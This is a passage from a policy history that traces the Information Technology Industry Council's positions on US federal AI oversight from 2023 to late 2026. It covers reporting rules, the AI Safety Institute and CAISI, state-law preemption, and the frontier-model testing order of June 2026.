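None of the three trade groups disputed BIS's authority under the Defense Production Act. Even the Chamber, which had warned agencies about the major questions doctrine a year earlier, did not raise it here. The groups also did not ask BIS to give up compute thresholds. SIIA and CCIA only wanted companies to count operations consistently, using principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The Center for Data Innovation was more critical. Besides its objection to compute, it worried that it would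 be hard to determine who owned or possessed a model in open-source projects, which often have many informal contributors.

BIS had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked the order, so the quarterly reports never began.

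## The AI Safety Institute, the revocation and ITI's position since

In late 2023, the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST to test AI models. In 2024, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that works on AI policy, led two letters asking Congress to secure the institute's future by writing it into law.

### The letters to Congress

The first letter, dated 29 July 2024, went to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee. More than 45 organizations signed it, according to *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024). They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as groups that want stronger safeguards on AI, such as Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute. The Senate committee planned to consider a bill on the institute later that week.

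The signatories mostly made a business case. They said many companies were holding back from using AI because they were unsure of the risks, and those outside the technology industry could not easily develop their own tests. They argued that the institute could bring experts together to write voluntary standards for everyone. They also cited a survey in which about half of small businesses named data privacy as a barrier to adopting AI, and about half named uncertainty over regulation. Voluntary standards might reassure a business about a product's quality, but they would not resolve uncertainty about what the law requires.

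They also pointed out that NIST has no regulatory authority and has long worked with companies. More than 200 organizations had joined the institute's consortium, which helps develop its guidelines. As evidence of the institute's value, the letter quoted praise from two consortium members, one of which was ITI.

In ARI's announcement, Oxman called trust in AI "a shared responsibility among industry, civil society, and government". He said the institute and its consortium were "critical to advancing collaborative research and development" and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation.

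ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) dated the second letter 21 October 2024 and released it the next day. It went to the party leaders in both chambers and had over 60 signatories, according to ARI's announcement, *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. Google, Anthropic, Intel and Cisco, which had not signed in July, joined this time, as did SIIA and TechNet.

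By then a committee in each chamber had approved a bill. The Senate's was S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act, from Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Todd Young. The House's was H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. The signatories wanted the two chambers to agree on a final text by the end of the year. Oxman said that by "permanently authorizing the AI Safety Institute", Congress could keep the United States from falling behind other governments.

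The October letter was also more specific about testing. ITI and the others asked Congress to fund an institute that would work on "pre-deployment testing and evaluation" of AI systems. ITI was supporting a federal role in examining new models a year after Lang had questioned the duty to report test results. The two positions are compatible because companies had to report to BIS but could choose whether to work with the institute.

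### Why the institute seemed at risk

Congress had never passed a law creating the institute, so a president could close it without asking Congress. Much of NIST's work on AI safety also came from Executive Order 14110, and President Trump's allies had made clear for months that he would revoke the order if he won. The signatories did not mention this danger in either letter. They wrote of the "certainty" a law would provide, a tactful way to seek votes from both parties in Congress two weeks before an election.

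Congress passed neither bill before its session ended, but the institute survived the revocation. The administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. The center kept a substantial role. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, welcomed the emphasis that President Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan placed on CAISI's standard-setting.

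The center also continued to test models. By June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to let it examine their models for national security risks before release, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary by Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. ITI got much of what it wanted from the institute without the law it had asked for, but the center still depends on the support of whoever is president.

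### The revocation and what lapsed

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled many of President Biden's other orders. The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that federal agencies had by then reported meeting nearly all of their deadlines under the AI order. Much of the work on the order's guidelines and studies was already complete, but it was unclear whether the new administration would keep the results.

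The reporting requirements, by contrast, were a continuing duty. In the ARI statement *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, MacKenzie said that the repeal ended the requirement for developers of the most advanced models to share safety test results with the government. The repeal also ended the interim thresholds and the duty to report large computing clusters, and it removed the instruction on which BIS had based its draft rule.

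President Trump did not change the Defense Production Act, however. A later president could order similar reports under section 705 without a new law, which would restart the dispute over whether the section allows them.

On 23 January President Trump set the new policy in a second order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Three senior officials had to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. President Trump also gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan, as King & Spalding's *Trump Administration Early Executive Orders Signal Shift in AI Policy* (2025) explains.

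The law firm did not regard this as complete deregulation. It expected fewer federal reporting duties but thought the states might fill the gap, leaving companies with more fragmented rules. ITI soon made this fragmentation its main concern.

ITI is not known to have issued a statement on the revocation that week, so its position has to be inferred from its later filings. The revocation removed the two features Lang had questioned, but it put at risk some things ITI had supported, including the order's assignments to NIST.

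### ITI's advice to the administration in 2025

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the AI Action Plan should contain. It received 10,068 responses, including ITI's, by the deadline of 15 March 2025, according to the government's page of submissions on the NITRD website.

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that ITI praised the administration's commitment to lighter regulation. But ITI wanted Congress to legislate, mainly to override state laws. It warned that without federal action, "a tidal wave of state legislative activity" could undermine the administration's aim of avoiding overregulation.

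This was a change of emphasis from 2023, when Strayer told senators that new legislation made sense only where existing law failed to address a specific harm. ITI was now asking for a federal law partly to prevent state laws. The two positions are consistent if the federal law fills real gaps and otherwise imposes few requirements. But a law that only stopped the states from acting would not meet Strayer's test, because it would address no harm from AI.

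The filing also covered uses of AI in defense, government purchasing, worker training and access to federal data. ITI recommended support for secure methods of training models and for systems that detect AI-driven cyberattacks. MeriTalk's report does not mention compute thresholds or mandatory reporting on models, which the revocation had made less pressing.

ITI returned to the subject of testing in May, when it advised the same office on a plan for AI research. According to *ITI Responds to White House AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI* (Edwards, 2025), it asked the government to improve standards and benchmarks for testing AI systems, adopt NIST's risk framework and support research on red-teaming. It also recommended working through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and investing in the National AI Research Resource. Lang had praised the research resource and NIST's testing work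 in her 2023 testimony. ITI was therefore asking a Republican administration to keep several parts of President Biden's program, though apparently not the reporting requirements.

ITI also added recommendations on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It wanted government and industry to develop standards for how agents communicate with one another, and reference designs to help people identify threats when several agents work together. ITI took a similar approach in November 2025, when its proposals on agents relied on existing frameworks and industry-led standards (Mitchell, 2025, *ITI proposes national AI strategy*).

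#### The AI Action Plan

Oxman welcomed the finished Action Plan in July 2025 as "a blueprint to usher in a new era of U.S. AI dominance". In his statement, which appears in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), he praised the plan's measures on energy, exports and the use of AI in government and business. He asked policymakers to modernize government technology and draw on the industry's expertise.

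Oxman's statement was much warmer than Lang's comment that President Biden had "attempted" to strike a balance. But Oxman did not criticize the earlier order, while others in the same collection did. NetChoice called the difference between the two administrations "effectively night and day", and Americans for Prosperity accused President Biden of trying to centrally control AI development. Oxman also did not mention testing, although BSA and Anthropic both mentioned the plan's provisions on it.

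#### The call for a single federal standard

In October 2025, ITI made a fuller request for preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, after the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked which regulations were holding AI back. *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation* (Smith, 2025) reports that ITI pointed to more than 1,000 state bills introduced that year and asked for a single risk-based federal standard that would preempt state rules. The number of bills overstates the burden, since many never become law, but companies do spend money tracking them.

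ITI also wanted agencies to revisit older policies, such as the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the Biden White House, so that they matched the Action Plan. This did not necessarily mean dropping the commitments, but ITI was asking the administration to reconsider a voluntary arrangement, whereas its objections in 2023 had been to a compulsory one.

Two other requests are in some tension with Oxman's earlier advice to the Senate. ITI called for a review of "outdated model risk management guidance", which is probably the guidance on financial models that he had cited as an example of regulators already at work. It also identified gaps in how the government approves medical devices, although Oxman had written that the Food and Drug Administration was regulating AI in such devices effectively. ITI could think existing rules worked and still want them updated, but by late 2025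 it was emphasizing their faults more than their adequacy.

On 10 December 2025, Oxman publicly called for the preemption of state AI laws. MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025) quotes his appeal to President Trump and Congress for a "clear, preemptive national framework". He wanted businesses of every size to be able to use AI without dealing with "fifty different regulatory regimes".

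A federal preemption law could also have overridden the California and New York laws that kept the order's compute threshold. Depending on what Congress put in its place, that could have removed the measure Lang had doubted. Oxman is not known to have made this argument. The two state laws also weaken his point about fifty regimes, because they use the same number to determine which large models to cover.

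### The order of June 2026

President Trump returned to the testing of advanced models on 2 June 2026 with an order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, then suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Mehta and Williams write that the technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea.

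The administration chose a voluntary framework instead. Developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the National Security Agency administers classified benchmarks whose results help determine which models the framework covers. Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026).

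The new framework differs from the reporting requirements in most respects:

| | President Biden's order, 2023 | President Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for selecting models | Training compute, under the interim test | Cyber capability, measured by classified benchmarks |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and red-team results | Access to the model |
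| Timing | During development, and before planned training | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Duty on companies | Compulsory | Voluntary |

The capability test meets Lang's request that officials specify the risk they have in mind, but the framework gives them less warning than reports on planned training would have. Because the benchmarks are classified, developers may also find it hard to predict whether their models will qualify.

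Lang's question about protecting sensitive information also still applies. Access to an unreleased model could reveal more than a written report on its tests, although a company worried about this can decline to take part.

MeriTalk's account of reactions to the order included no comment from ITI, but the industry representatives it quoted were mostly favorable. Bill Wright of the data-storage company Everpure preferred the voluntary review to "rigid pre-clearance rules". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, was also glad that the order avoided mandatory licensing, but he warned the administration not to use the process to punish companies for political reasons.

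### Flynn's testimony

Mike Flynn testified for ITI before the Senate banking committee nine days after the order was signed. He called it a "constructive, pro-innovation step" and supported its cooperation between developers, the government and trusted partners. He also praised CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, for its work assessing the abilities of the most advanced models, and asked Congress to put CAISI into law and increase its funding. ITI had made the same request nearly two years earlier, in the first letter on the institute.

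Flynn did not mention compute thresholds, reporting requirements for model developers or preemption. The hearing was about innovation, affordability and American leadership, and much of his testimony concerned trade and export controls, so these omissions do not show that ITI had changed its position.

Flynn did, however, link compute to capability, saying that developers had rapidly improved AI by combining more data, better system designs and more compute. He also said the latest models could find and fix software vulnerabilities at "extraordinary scale and speed". His account is close to the reasoning behind compute thresholds, but he named two other causes of progress, and his account doesn't contradict Lang's cautiously worded doubt.

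Flynn's comments on sharing information suggest what ITI would accept in place of compulsory reports. He wanted a long-term renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal liability when they share details of cyber threats and software flaws. He recommended drawing on experience with that law to counter distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a better one. American companies could then tell the government and each other about foreign attempts to copy their models. They would have a clear reason to share this information and legal protection when they did, but because sharing would be voluntary, companies with the most to hide may not take part.

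Flynn directly opposed one compulsory measure, the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress that would require companies to track the AI chips they export. He accepted that a company might have good commercial reasons to verify a chip's location but argued that a government mandate would make foreign customers fear American control over the technology. The cluster reports under President Biden's order had also included locations, but Flynn's objection concerned sales abroad and would not apply to data centers in the United States.

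He also opposed writing the technical limits for export controls into law for years at a time, because Congress could not predict how the technology would develop. He preferred to leave those decisions to BIS, and supported increasing its budget by $215 million, or about 90 percent. ITI evidently had no general objection to a stronger BIS. Flynn applied his reasoning about Congress only to exports, but it would also favor letting officials update a compute threshold, as President Biden's order did, over fixing one in a statute.

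### Preemption loses ground

A week before Flynn testified, House members had proposed much of what ITI wanted. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported on a bipartisan draft that would also put existing federal AI programs into law. The draft involved Obernolte, a sponsor of the earlier House bill on the AI Safety Institute, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Three years of preemption would have been less than the lasting national standard ITI had requested, but would have given companies some relief from state laws while Congress worked on one.

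By the end of November the industry had lost a fight over preemption in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, including a revised bill from Trahan. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating these models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws.

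These powers go far beyond anything in President Biden's order. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this requirement would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The voluntary approach that Flynn praised in June had lasted about six months.

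ITI is not known to have responded to the three bills individually, but on 7 December 2026 it announced its own federal safety framework for frontier AI (ITI, 2026). It called this a "unified regulatory approach" for the new Congress, which takes office in January 2027. In 2023 Oxman had asked Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than whole classes of technology, but a framework for frontier AI starts with a class of models. Such a framework also needs a way to decide which models count as frontier, the problem Lang had asked the Commerce Department to solve three years earlier.
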